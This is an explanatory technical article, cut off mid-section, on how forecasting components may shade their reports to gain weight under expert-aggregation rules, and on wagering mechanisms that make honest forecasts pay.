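# Strategic misreporting by learned components in forecast aggregation and wagering mechanisms

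## Experts, weights and scoring rules

Forecast aggregation combines several forecasts of the same event into one. Every evening, a weather service might run three computer models that each estimate the probability of rain the next day. Another program, the aggregator, takes a weighted average of the three estimates, and the service publishes the result. Each model's weight rises or falls with its record. Election forecasting works in much the same way. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) uses as its motivating example FiveThirtyEight, a website that weighted pollsters partly by past performance and published the ratings.

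A weight of this kind is also a reward. If a forecaster benefits from having more weight, it may earn the most by reporting a forecast that differs from what it believes, depending on how the rule calculates weights.

Mathematicians call the general set-up prediction with expert advice. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) traces the problem back to Hannan and Cover. The "expert" may be a model, a program or a person, so we call it a component. We call the papers' "learner" or "mechanism" the aggregator.

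### One round of forecasting

Each day runs through the same steps.

1. Each component forms a belief *b*, the probability it assigns to rain.
2. Each component sends the aggregator a report *p*, which may or may not equal *b*.
3. The aggregator makes its own forecast from the reports and the current weights.
4. The outcome *r* arrives: 1 for rain, 0 for a dry day.
5. A loss function turns each report and the outcome into a penalty ℓ between 0 and 1.
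6. The aggregator adjusts the weights and the next round begins.

In the classical theory, a component makes a prediction in a single step. Roughgarden and Schrijvers split this into forming a belief and reporting a prediction, so that the two could differ. The aggregator never observes the beliefs, so it can use only the reports.

For the last step two rules are standard. Multiplicative weights uses

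w ← w(1 − ηℓ)

and Hedge uses

w ← w · exp(−ηℓ).

Here *w* is the component's raw weight, a running score that usually starts at 1, and η is the learning rate, which sets how much one day's result changes *w*. Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced Hedge in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, using the example of a gambler who divides each race's stake among his friends according to how well they have been doing. The two rules nearly agree when ηℓ is small, because 1 − x is the first-order approximation of exp(−x). In both, a component's influence depends on its normalised weight, π, which is its raw weight divided by the total.

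Suppose the three rain models start with equal weights and report 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and it rains. The loss is quadratic, (p − r)², and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Model | Report | Loss | Raw weight, multiplicative weights | Normalised | Raw weight, Hedge | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.980 | 0.369 | 0.980 | 0.365 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.920 | 0.347 | 0.923 | 0.344 |
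| C | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.755 | 0.284 | 0.783 | 0.291 |

Every raw weight fell, even that of model A, which did well. But A's normalised weight rose from 0.333 to 0.369 under multiplicative weights, because the other two models' raw weights fell further. If the models sent the same reports the next day, the weighted average would rise from 0.567 to 0.589.

The aggregator can also use the weights to pick a single component at random, with probability equal to its normalised weight, and adopt that report whole. In the round above, averaging gives a forecast of 0.567 and a loss of 0.188, while selection gives a loss of 0.04, 0.16 or 0.49 with equal probability, or 0.23 on average. For any convex loss, including the quadratic, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the loss of an average is no greater than the average of the losses. Selection is still worth studying, partly because some decisions do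 not allow averaging (only one contractor can get the job, for example) and partly because the aggregator may have only one report to work with.

The second situation is called bandit feedback. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, illustrate it with a programme that invites one weather forecaster a day from a pool and never learns what the others would have said. Under full information, the aggregator receives every report every round and can compute every loss. Under bandit feedback, it has to estimate the losses, usually by dividing the selected component's loss by the probability of selecting it and entering zero for the others. A component with a 25% chance of selection and a loss of 0.09 then gets an estimated loss of 0.36 on the days it is selected and zero on the rest. This estimate is correct on average but varies a lot from day to day. Bandit feedback also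 has a practical advantage. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, observe that only the selected component needs to form a belief, which matters when doing so takes costly research.

### What the regret guarantee promises

The yardstick for an aggregator is regret: its own total loss minus the total loss of the best single component, with the best chosen in hindsight. Over T rounds and K components,

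R = Σₜ ℓ(p̄ₜ, rₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓ(pᵢₜ, rₜ),

where p̄ₜ is the aggregator's forecast in round t and pᵢₜ is component i's report. If the aggregator selects at random, the figure of interest is the expected value.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the bound for Hedge as

E[R] ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/2.

Raising the learning rate η shrinks one term of the bound and increases the other. If η is too small, the aggregator is slow to drop bad components, and if it is too large, the aggregator overreacts to single days. The bound is smallest at η = √(2 ln K / T), where it equals √(2T ln K). For three components and 1,000 days, this gives a learning rate of 0.047 and a bound of about 47 units of loss, or 0.047 a day. (The table uses a rate of 0.5 to make the movement visible.) Over 100,000 days, the bound per day drops to about 0.005. The bound grows slowly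 with the number of components. With 3,000 instead of three, the 1,000-day bound rises from 47 to about 127.

The proof in Freund and Schapire uses the total of the components' raw weights. When the aggregator loses heavily, components with a lot of weight must also have lost heavily, so the total shrinks. But the total is always at least the raw weight of the best component, which shrinks only because of that component's own losses. The aggregator's losses therefore cannot be much larger than the best component's.

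Theorists say that an algorithm with this property has "no regret". The term is slightly misleading because regret may keep growing, but it grows more slowly than T, so the regret per round goes to zero. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the forecasts are good. If all three rain models are poor, the aggregator may be about as poor as the best of them.

For general losses, no algorithm can improve on the square-root bound by more than a constant factor, as Freund and Schapire note. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, put the worst-case regret of the classic multiplicative-weights algorithm at √(T ln K / 2), half the textbook figure. The best possible play against a worst-case opponent is harder to determine. For the version of the game that stops at a random time, Calder and Drenska report explicit values only for up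 to five experts. For the quadratic loss, however, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, cite a result of Kivinen and Warmuth that Hedge, when it mixes reports and uses a suitable η, has regret of order ln K, which does not grow with T.

These results are widely usable because they assume so little. Freund and Schapire require only that losses lie between 0 and 1. They allow an adversary to choose the losses after seeing the weights, and *Robust Online Learning* (2026) relies on the same generality to cover experts that adapt from round to round. The theorem therefore still holds when a component shades its reports, meaning that it states a probability other than its belief in order to gain.

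### Proper losses

The choice of loss function decides what a component should report if all it wants is a low expected penalty. A loss is proper if, whatever the belief, reporting that belief gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The idea began in meteorology. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and McCarthy stated the general condition clearly in 1956. (Many papers flip the sign and speak of a score to maximise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, do so, and nothing of substance changes.)

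Brier's answer was the quadratic loss. Take a component that believes rain has probability *b* and reports *p*. By its own lights it will suffer (1 − p)² with probability b and p² with probability 1 − b, so its expected loss is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report. The first is zero when p = b and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the expected loss, which makes the loss strictly proper. With a belief of 0.7, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30.

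The absolute loss |p − r| looks just as reasonable and behaves quite differently. The expected loss is now

b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + p(1 − 2b),

which is a straight line in p, and a straight line has its minimum at one end. If b is above one half, the line slopes down and the best report is 1; if b is below one half, the best report is 0. The component with a belief of 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 from honesty and 0.30 from claiming certainty. Roughgarden and Schrijvers connect this to a known fact about the absolute loss, that it elicits the median of a forecaster's distribution, and for an event that either happens or does not the median is 0 or 1. The problem is a live one, since by their account FiveThirtyEight's ratings at the time measured pollsters mainly by absolute error.

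### Reports, beliefs and truthfulness

The regret formula calculates losses from the components' reports, so the best component in hindsight is the one whose reports had the lowest total loss. The theorem does not cover what the components believed. Roughgarden and Schrijvers call guarantees about reported losses "not immediately meaningful" once components can misreport.

An aggregator can have zero regret and still do much worse than it would have with honest reports. Suppose one of the rain models believes the chance of rain is 0.7 every day for 1,000 days, it rains on 700 of them, and the model always reports 1. Its reports incur a total quadratic loss of 300, whereas its beliefs would have incurred 210. If the other two models are worse on both counts and the aggregator follows this one from the first day, the aggregator's regret is zero. Its loss is still 90 higher than it would have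 been with honest reports. That is nearly twice the regret of 47 that the Hedge bound allows over that period, and the gap stays at 0.09 a day however long the series runs.

Belief regret counts that shortfall. It keeps the aggregator's actual loss and changes the comparison, putting beliefs where the reports were:

belief regret = Σₜ ℓ(p̄ₜ, rₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓ(bᵢₜ, rₜ).

Komiyama and colleagues use this definition, and Freeman and colleagues call the same quantity strategic regret. It can be higher or lower than ordinary regret. If it had rained on 900 of the 1,000 days, the model's exaggerated reports would have had a total loss of 100 and its timid beliefs 130, so the aggregator would have gained from the exaggeration, but it cannot count on such luck. Zimmert and Marinov make the general point that there is no hope of low regret against beliefs unless something ties the reports to them.

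The usual tie is truthfulness, which many papers call incentive compatibility. An aggregator's rule is truthful if no misreport does better for a component than its belief. In the version that Freeman and colleagues use, "better" refers to the component's expected normalised weight in the next round:

E[πₜ₊₁ | report b] ≥ E[πₜ₊₁ | report p], for every p.

The expectation is calculated from the component's own belief about the outcome, even if that belief is wrong. The inequality must hold in every round, after every history and whatever the other components report, so a component doesn't need to predict their reports to choose its own well. When the inequality holds and components report their beliefs honestly, the two kinds of regret are equal.

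Strict truthfulness also requires that the honest report be the only best one. A rule that ignored the record and kept the weights of all three rain models at one third forever would be truthful in the weak sense, since no report could change the weights, but it would learn nothing. The design problem is to achieve both truthfulness and vanishing regret.

Authors also differ over what a component maximises. Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume it maximises its raw weight. Freeman and colleagues use the normalised weight instead, because doubling every component's raw weight does not change any component's influence. Both papers deal mainly with myopic components, which consider only the next round, whereas Komiyama and colleagues require honest reporting to be optimal for a forward-looking component, which may value its chance of selection in any later round.

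The literature calls components that report in this way "strategic" or "selfish". These terms mean that a component gives the report that scores best for it, without implying conscious intent. How a trained model might come to pursue weight is a separate question.

A proper loss does not by itself ensure honest reports from a component that gains from influence. Honest reporting minimises the component's expected loss, but the component is maximising its share of the total weight. Its loss affects both the numerator of that share, which is its own raw weight, and the denominator, which is the sum of all the raw weights.

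## How misreporting raises a component's weight under standard rules

Statisticians took up this problem in the 1980s. Bayarri and DeGroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, imagine a decision maker who asks several experts for their probability distributions over some quantity, gives each expert a prior weight, and updates the weights after seeing the value. Each expert wants the largest possible weight after the update. Under Bayes' rule, the update multiplies an expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to what happened, then divides by the total:

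πᵢ ← πᵢ pᵢ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(x),

where pᵢ(x) is the probability that expert i reported for the value x.

Take a newcomer whose weight is close to zero. The other experts' weighted average puts the chance of rain at 0.2, and the newcomer believes it is 0.3. If the newcomer reports p, its weight grows by a factor of p/0.2 when it rains and (1 − p)/0.8 when it stays dry. The factor it expects is

0.3 · p/0.2 + 0.7 · (1 − p)/0.8 = 0.875 + 0.625p.

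An honest report gives 1.06, while a report of 1 gives 1.5. A newcomer that maximises expected weight therefore reports that rain is certain, even though it thinks a dry day is more than twice as likely and would lose all its weight if the day were dry. *Learning from Experts*, a survey by Valsecchi (2008), gives the general result that an expert with a prior weight near zero bets everything on one outcome.

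An expert with more weight has reason to be more careful, because its report changes the total weight. Suppose three experts have equal weights, two of them report 0.2, and the third believes 0.5. The third expert does best by reporting 0.6, which gives it an expected share of the weight of 0.400, compared with 0.397 if it reports 0.5.

Bayarri and DeGroot also asked which utility function would make honest reporting always optimal for an expert. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) summarises their answer as a logarithmic utility for the weight. Valsecchi gives the exact form as the logarithm of the expert's own weight divided by the combined weight of the others. After the update, this logarithm equals log pᵢ(x) plus terms that the expert cannot influence, so its expected value is highest when the report equals the belief. An expert who wrongly reports certainty gets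 a utility of minus infinity, which rules out the newcomer's gamble.

For a yes-or-no event, the probability that a component gave to the actual outcome is 1 − |p − r|. Bayes' update is therefore the same as multiplicative weights with the absolute loss and a learning rate of 1. Two features of this update push reports away from beliefs. First, it multiplies the raw weight by a factor that is linear in the report. Second, it divides by the total, so the value of extra raw weight depends on how the other components did. Later papers studied the two effects separately.

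### An update factor that does not reward honesty

Roughgarden and Schrijvers leave out the division and let each component maximise its expected raw weight. The update multiplies the old weight by a factor f(p, r) that depends only on the component's report and the outcome. The old weight is already fixed when the component reports, so it picks the report with the highest expected factor. The rule is truthful exactly when f is a proper score.

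This condition applies to the whole factor, so a proper loss may not be enough. Multiplicative weights with the quadratic loss meets the condition, because 1 − η(p − r)² is highest in expectation where the expected loss is lowest. Hedge with the same loss doesn't, because its factor, exp(−η(p − r)²), is convex in the loss, so a gamble between a very good and a very bad result can raise the expected factor. With a learning rate of 0.5, a component that believes 0.7 maximises its expected raw weight by reporting about 0.75. With a rate of 0.047, which suits a run of 1,000 days, the best report is about 0.704.

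The absolute loss produces much larger distortions. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' first example, two components start with a weight of 1 each under multiplicative weights. The first component believes 0.49 and the second believes 1. The first component's expected weight is

1 − η(0.49 + 0.02p),

so its best report is 0. The second reports its belief of 1. The average belief is 0.745, a fairly clear forecast of rain, but the aggregator sees one report of 0 and one of 1 with equal weights. If it has to choose an outcome, it can only break the tie arbitrarily. The component gains very little from this, since rounding 0.49 down to 0 lowers its expected loss only from 0.4998 to 0.49. It needs no information about its rival, however. Rounding is the best choice whatever the others report.

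Components in this model gain nothing by colluding, even if they can share out their weight afterwards. Each component's raw weight depends only on its own report, so a group maximises its expected total when each member maximises its own expected weight. If f is a proper score, each member does this by reporting honestly.

### What the absolute loss costs the aggregator

An aggregator evaluated by absolute loss could get honest reports by updating weights with a proper score instead. But Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that this mismatch between the score used for weights and the loss used for evaluation worsens the aggregator's performance. They measure performance as the ratio of the aggregator's total loss to the loss that the best component's beliefs would have incurred, in the worst case and over a long run. In their paper, a deterministic aggregator must pick 0 or 1 each round and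 follows the side with more weight, while a randomised one may give a probability.

| Aggregator | Update | Components | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Standard | Honest | 2 |
| Deterministic | Standard | Seek raw weight | At least 4 |
| Deterministic | Spherical score | Seek raw weight | Between 2.2 and 3.41 |
| Randomised | Standard | Honest | 1 |
| Randomised, with rounding | Quadratic score | Seek raw weight | At most 2.62 |

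The factor of 4 comes from a construction in which one component always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of what the aggregator picks. The aggregator's loss over T rounds is T. Exactly one component is wrong each round, so the better one is wrong at most half the time. If each wrong report came from a belief just on the wrong side of one half, the belief's loss would be about 0.5, compared with 1 for the report. The total loss of the better component's beliefs would then be at most about T/4.

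The spherical score does better because it is strictly proper. Its update factor is

f = 1 − η(1 − (1 − |p − r|) / √(p² + (1 − p)²)),

and it guarantees a ratio of at most 2 + √2, or 3.41. The randomised aggregator uses the quadratic score and rounds its combined forecast to 0 below 0.382 and to 1 above 0.618. The rounding is there for the sake of the proof. A bounded proper score is nearly flat close to certainty, so components that are almost certain and right lose hardly any weight. Without rounding, the aggregator could keep taking small losses while the total weight barely shrank, and the usual argument needs the total to shrink whenever the aggregator loses.

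No proper score brings the ratio down to what honest components would allow. A component that always reports one half has the same average absolute loss, 0.5 a round, as one that always reports 0 or 1 and is right every other round. A strictly proper score cannot rate the two equally, because a component with a belief of one half could then report 0 or 1 without expecting a worse score. The score must therefore favour the component that reports one half, which builds up more weight than its absolute loss justifies.

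An adversary can exploit the surplus. For a long first phase, one component reports one half while two others report 0 and 1, and the outcome always goes against the aggregator. All three end the phase with the same absolute loss, but the first has more weight. In the second phase, that component reports 1, one of the others reports 0, and the outcome is always 0. The aggregator follows the wrong component until the surplus runs out. With the quadratic score, the adversary can devote one round in nine to the second phase. For every nine rounds, the aggregator loses 9 and the best component loses 4, a ratio of 2.25.

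A smaller learning rate does not help, because it reduces both the surplus and the speed at which the aggregator corrects itself. Randomising does not remove the problem either. Whenever the deterministic aggregator errs, at least half the weight is on the wrong side, so a randomised one loses at least 0.5. Its ratio in the same example is at least 1.125, and a ratio that stays above 1 means regret per round never goes to zero.

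The revelation principle, which economists usually use to dismiss updates that are not truthful, does not work here. It converts a rule that works well with strategic reports into a truthful rule that takes the beliefs and computes the strategic reports itself. The conversion fails because a report affects both the component's weight and the aggregator's forecast. Roughgarden and Schrijvers instead prove directly that untruthful updates also fail if the best report varies continuously with the belief or does not always rise with it. This result covers multiplicative weights and Hedge with the absolute loss. They conclude that no "natural" algorithm has vanishing regret.

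The conclusion applies only to the absolute loss and to rules that multiply each weight by a factor based on that component's own report. With the quadratic loss, multiplicative weights is truthful in the raw-weight model and keeps its usual regret bound.

Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical ones, so Roughgarden and Schrijvers ran simulations. Ten components moved at random between a good state, where their beliefs were mostly close to the truth, and a bad one, where their beliefs favoured the wrong outcome. Under the standard update the components rounded their reports to 0 or 1, and under three truthful updates they reported their beliefs. After 10,000 rounds the truthful updates had about 1.02 times the loss of the best component, while the standard update had levelled off between 1.15 and 1.2 times. After 200,000 rounds the ratios were about 1.003 and 1.14.

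The three truthful updates performed about equally well on these data, which suggests that honest reports mattered more than the choice of score. The vanishing gap is consistent with the impossibility result because the simulation had no adversary. On sequences built like the one in the proof, the truthful updates were close to the theoretical lower bounds, at about 2.25 for the quadratic score and 2.21 for the spherical score. The simulation assumes that every component rounds perfectly from the first day, so it measures the damage from shading but not its likelihood.

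### Dividing by the total

When weights are normalised, a component can gain by shading its report even if the update factor is a proper score. Freeman and colleagues show this for multiplicative weights with the quadratic loss, which is truthful for raw weights. In their example, all components start with equal weights, one believes the probability is 0.5, and all the others report 0.

This example has three components and a learning rate of 0.5. Each of the two rivals loses half its raw weight if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. The table compares an honest report with the best one, about 0.533.

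| | Rain | Dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' combined raw weight | 1 | 2 | |
| Own raw weight, report 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Own share, report 0.5 | 0.4667 | 0.3043 | 0.38551 |
| Own raw weight, report 0.533 | 0.891 | 0.858 | 0.8745 |
| Own share, report 0.533 | 0.4712 | 0.3002 | 0.38568 |

The shaded report lowers the component's expected raw weight slightly, as it must under a proper score. It raises the expected share because it moves raw weight from the dry outcome to the rainy one, where a unit of it buys more. If the component has raw weight *a* and its rivals have *S* between them, its share is a/(a + S), and a small amount of extra raw weight raises that share at the rate

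V = S/(a + S)².

At the honest report, V is 0.284 if it rains and 0.242 if it stays dry. Raising the report p a little adds raw weight in proportion to 1 − p when it rains and removes it in proportion to p when it does not. For a belief b, the best report balances the two effects:

p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − b) · V(rain)/V(dry).

The component thus reports its true odds multiplied by the ratio of the values of weight in the two outcomes. At the best report, these values are 0.280 and 0.245, a ratio of 1.14, so a component whose true probability is 0.5 reports 0.533.

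The formula also gives the direction of the misreport. For a given a, V is largest when S equals a. When the rivals together outweigh the component, their losses make its own weight more valuable, so it shifts its report away from their forecast, towards the outcome in which they lose weight. When the component outweighs all its rivals combined, it shifts its report towards their forecast. Its share is already so high when they fail that extra weight adds little, so it gains more by keeping weight for the case where they are right. In this example, a single equal rival is enough to reverse the direction, and if that rival reports 0, the component's best report is about 0.486.

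In the three-component example the gain is tiny. The expected share rises by 0.00018, less than one part in two thousand. Three things determine how far this carries over to other cases:

- **The learning rate.** With a rate of 0.047, the best report is about 0.504 and the gain is less than two ten-millionths. The amount of shading falls roughly in proportion to the learning rate, and the gain falls roughly with its cube.
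- **The number of rivals.** One might expect normalisation to matter less in a crowd, where a single report hardly moves the total. But the outcome still moves it if the rivals agree with each other. With nine rivals reporting 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the best report is about 0.62, and the expected share rises from 0.1257 to 0.1266, or by about 0.8%.
- **What the component knows.** The component has to guess its rivals' reports before sending its own. If it reports 0.533 in the three-component example and the rivals turn out to have reported 1, it loses about three times what it hoped to gain. That report beats honesty only if the component is more than about 75% sure that its rivals said 0.

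Under normalisation, a component has to guess what its rivals will report to gain from misreporting, whereas under the absolute loss it can gain by rounding its report without knowing anything about them. Freeman and colleagues consider this guesswork a drawback in itself, because under a rule that is not truthful, a component has to reason about the algorithm and everyone else's reports before choosing its own.

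They also prove a similar counterexample for gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts the weights in small steps in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss, so the problem isn't limited to multiplicative weights. It is less clear how much the problem harms forecasts in practice. Their experiments on real forecasts gave the competing algorithms the same reports, so the results don't show how much harm shading would have done. Freeman and colleagues say the most important remaining question is how to quantify the trade-off between imperfect incentives and learning guarantees.

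### Which weight does a component want?

Under multiplicative weights with the quadratic loss, a component that maximises its raw weight has no incentive to misreport, so Roughgarden and Schrijvers could move straight on to the absolute loss. A component that maximises its normalised weight can gain by misreporting, even though the quadratic loss is proper. Bayarri and DeGroot had already worked with normalised weights, but they offered no guarantee about the accuracy of the combined forecast.

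Freeman and colleagues argue that normalised weight is the better model because reputation tends to be relative. Their case is strongest when the aggregator averages reports or selects a component at random, since a component's normalised weight is then its influence.

The raw-weight model fits best where outsiders judge a score by itself. Roughgarden and Schrijvers have in mind pollsters, who could lose future business if FiveThirtyEight gives them a low rating. A client who looks only at one pollster's rating responds to something like a raw weight, while a client who compares several pollsters responds to something closer to a share, so the same published rating can create both incentives.

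The rounding result applies less well to pollsters, because reports collapse to 0 or 1 only for yes-or-no events. A poll estimates vote shares, and the median is a sensible estimate of a vote share. Roughgarden and Schrijvers say that they do not aim to model the website in detail, and they present no evidence that pollsters adjusted their results to improve their ratings. Their evidence of misreporting comes from consumer weather forecasters, who have reported a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain. These forecasters misreported to please their audience rather than to get more weight in an aggregate forecast.

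Freeman and colleagues also cite the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting contest. The project scored its forecasters individually and rewarded the top 2% with perks such as paid conference travel. A forecaster there cares about rank, which neither kind of weight fully captures. Rewarding only the top scorers creates a separate incentive to exaggerate.

Both models also assume that a component values every unit of weight equally. If it is averse to risk, it will shade its report towards one half even under a proper score, giving up some expected weight for a more predictable result. Bayarri and DeGroot's logarithmic utility is the special case in which the attitude to risk exactly cancels the distortion from Bayes' update. Although an aggregator can rarely choose its components' preferences, it can choose how to update their weights. If the total before normalisation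 stayed the same whatever the reports and the outcome, the denominator would no longer give components a reason to shade. Freeman and colleagues use this idea to build a truthful update for normalised weights. They take it from wagering mechanisms, in which forecasters put up stakes and the losers' money goes to the winners.

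## Wagering mechanisms that reward honest forecasts

The most familiar wagering mechanism is the betting pool at a racetrack. Everyone stakes money on an outcome, and the people who chose correctly divide the whole pool in proportion to their stakes. Economists call this parimutuel betting. It needs no outside money, but betting on the likelier outcome isn't always the most profitable choice. Suppose the pool holds 30 on rain and 10 on a dry day, and a newcomer with a small stake believes the chance of rain is 0.6. Per unit staked, a winning bet returns about 1.33 on rain and about 4 on a dry day. The newcomer expects 0.8 per unit from rain and 1.6 from a dry day, so it bets on a dry day even though it thinks rain is more likely.

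The best bet depends on everyone else's bets because the payout divides the pool by the winners' total stake. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) solve this problem with two changes. The first multiplies every profit and loss by the winners' share of the pool, which cancels the division. A bettor then does best by choosing the outcome it thinks more likely, whatever the others do. But a bettor that gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 still places the same bet as one that gives it 0.9. The second change therefore lets participants report probabilities and scores those reports with a proper scoring rule instead of marking them right or wrong.

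### The weighted-score mechanism

The result is the weighted-score mechanism, which first appeared in an earlier paper by Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*. Each component submits a report and a stake before the outcome is known. Afterwards, component i receives

paymentᵢ = mᵢ (1 − ℓᵢ + Σⱼ mⱼℓⱼ / M),

where mᵢ is its stake, ℓᵢ is its loss (between 0 and 1) and M is the total of all stakes. The last term is the stake-weighted average loss, which includes the component's own. A component makes a profit if its loss is below this average.

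This example has three components and uses the quadratic loss.

| Component | Stake | Report | Loss if rain | Payment if rain | Payment if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 13.525 | 5.025 |
| B | 10 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 12.025 | 9.525 |
| C | 20 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 14.450 | 25.450 |
| Total | 40 | | | 40 | 40 |

If it rains, the average loss is 0.3625, so A receives 10 × (1 − 0.01 + 0.3625). The payments always add up to the stakes, because components with below-average loss gain what those with above-average loss give up. The payments would be the same if every pair of components made a private bet in which the one with the larger loss paid the other mᵢmⱼ/M times the difference in their losses. In the rainy case, C pays 3.15 to A and 2.40 to B, and B pays 0.375 to A.

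To see why honesty is the best policy, separate the component's own loss from the rest of the average:

paymentᵢ = mᵢ [1 − (1 − mᵢ/M) ℓᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ mⱼℓⱼ / M].

A component's report affects its payment only through its loss, ℓᵢ. As long as someone else has a stake, ℓᵢ has a fixed negative coefficient, so the component maximizes its expected payment by minimizing its expected loss. With a proper loss, reporting its belief does this.

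Including a component's own loss in the average refunds part of that loss. C has half the pool, so it gets back half. The refund weakens C's incentive to be accurate but doesn't change its best report. Unlike the total that normalises weights, M doesn't change with the outcome, so it gives C no reason to shade its report.

The proof assumes that the size of the pool gives no information about the outcome. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, an uninformed component stakes 1, a fully informed one stakes 10, and another stakes 10 only when it has learned that the event will not happen. A large pool is then a sign that the event will not happen. It also reduces the uninformed component's refund, which increases its loss from errors in that case. The uninformed component therefore reports 0.494 instead of its belief of 0.5. This bias shrinks roughly in proportion as the number of participants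 grows. It disappears if everyone knows the stakes in advance, as when the stakes are the components' current weights, which *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) describes.

The theory also assumes that components do not revise their beliefs in response to each other's bets. That seems reasonable for software that forecasts in a single pass. In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Devanur and colleagues (2014) give the example of an advertising exchange where companies' algorithms bet within milliseconds on whether a user will respond to an advert. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) builds on the weighted-score mechanism to combine language models' forecasts.

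### The axioms and what they rule out

The 2008 paper proves that this is the only mechanism that satisfies a set of five properties, provided that payments vary smoothly with the reports. The designer can choose only the proper loss, which may depend on the size of the pool.

| Property | Requirement | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance | Payments always add up to the stakes | Paying each component a quadratic score from outside funds |
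| Anonymity | Only reports and stakes matter, not names | Better terms for a favoured component |
| Truthfulness | A component's belief is its best report, whatever the others report | Parimutuel betting |
| Normality | If a change of report raises one component's expected payment, it raises nobody else's | Letting some components' reports set the scale for scoring others |
| Sybilproofness | Splitting or merging stakes behind the same report changes neither the group's total nor anyone else's payment | Comparing each component with the plain average of the others |

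Sybilproofness matters most where new identities are easy to create, as they are for software. Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive scoring rules, which came before the weighted-score mechanism, are not sybilproof. They pay each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others, without stakes. Suppose a forecaster in a group of three expects to beat the average of the other two by 0.3. If it enters a second time under another name, each copy faces three opponents, including the other copy, and expects to beat their average by 0.2. The forecaster then expects 0.4 in total. Additional copies raise the total towards a limit of 0.6.

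Stake-weighting removes this gain. If C splits its 20 into two stakes of 10 and both identities report 0.2, each receives 7.225 when it rains, and the total is still 14.45. Giving the two identities different reports would only lower C's expected total, because each part of the stake earns most when its report matches C's belief. In a one-shot wager, then, C's influence depends on how much it stakes and not on how many names it uses. (False identities cause other problems in reputation systems, where a newcomer may start with a clean record.)

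Under this mechanism, an honest component never expects to lose money, because by its own beliefs no other report has a lower expected loss. When components disagree, these expectations cannot all be right, because profits sum to zero. A component that expects a profit also expects a larger one from a higher stake, which gives it a reason to stake more.

In their later paper, Lambert and colleagues impose a stronger condition than truthfulness. A component's expected share must rise whenever its report moves closer to the true probability, and fall whenever another component's report does. If the mechanism must also be anonymous and sybilproof, and only relative stakes may matter, quadratic loss is the only choice. The one free constant, between 0 and 1, scales all the transfers. They set it to 1 because with any lower value every component would be certain to keep part of its stake.

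### How disagreement creates a sure profit

Truthfulness concerns a single component's expected payment. Chen and colleagues point out that a component can also make a guaranteed profit, which economists call arbitrage, whenever the others disagree.

Suppose C has no forecast of its own but can predict exactly that A and B will report 0.9 and 0.6. If C reports their average, 0.75, it receives 20.225 for its stake of 20 whether or not it rains, because the quadratic loss is convex. Any report from about 0.708 to 0.765 protects C from a loss in either outcome.

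The mechanism is still truthful. If C believed the chance of rain was 0.2, it would expect 23.25 from reporting 0.2, more than the guaranteed 20.225. To be sure of the profit, C would also have to know the other reports in advance, which simultaneous betting is meant to prevent. The flaw is that a component can earn money without contributing any information.

Components that coordinate do not have this problem because they can share their planned reports. Suppose A and B agree to report 0.75 each, while C honestly reports 0.2.

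| Combined payment to A and B | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports of 0.9 and 0.6 | 25.550 | 14.550 |
| Both report 0.75 | 25.775 | 14.775 |
| Gain | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The gain comes entirely from C. A and B can share it equally with side payments: B gives A 0.75 if it rains, and A gives B 2.25 if it does not. Each then ends up 0.1125 better off in both outcomes than it would have been with an honest report. In general, a group with combined stake G gains

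(1 − G/M) · Σᵢ mᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)²,

where the sum covers the group's members and p̄ is their stake-weighted average belief. The gain is zero if they agree, or if they own the whole pool and have nobody to take money from.

Lambert and colleagues described their mechanism as group strategyproof, meaning that a group maximises its expected total only if every member reports honestly. This is correct if the group judges its total by a single probability. But A and B disagree about the probability of rain, and they gain by coordinating, whichever of them is right.

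In this example, coordination leaves the stake-weighted average of the three reports at 0.475. But it makes A and B look equally accurate, even though one of them may be much better, so an aggregator that sets future weights from these results has no basis for giving the better one more weight.

### Designs that remove arbitrage

Chen and colleagues remove the lone component's sure profit by changing what they compare it with. In place of the average loss of the others, they use the loss of one benchmark forecast, qᵢ, which they calculate from the others' reports. The profit becomes

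mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M) · (ℓ(qᵢ) − ℓ(pᵢ)).

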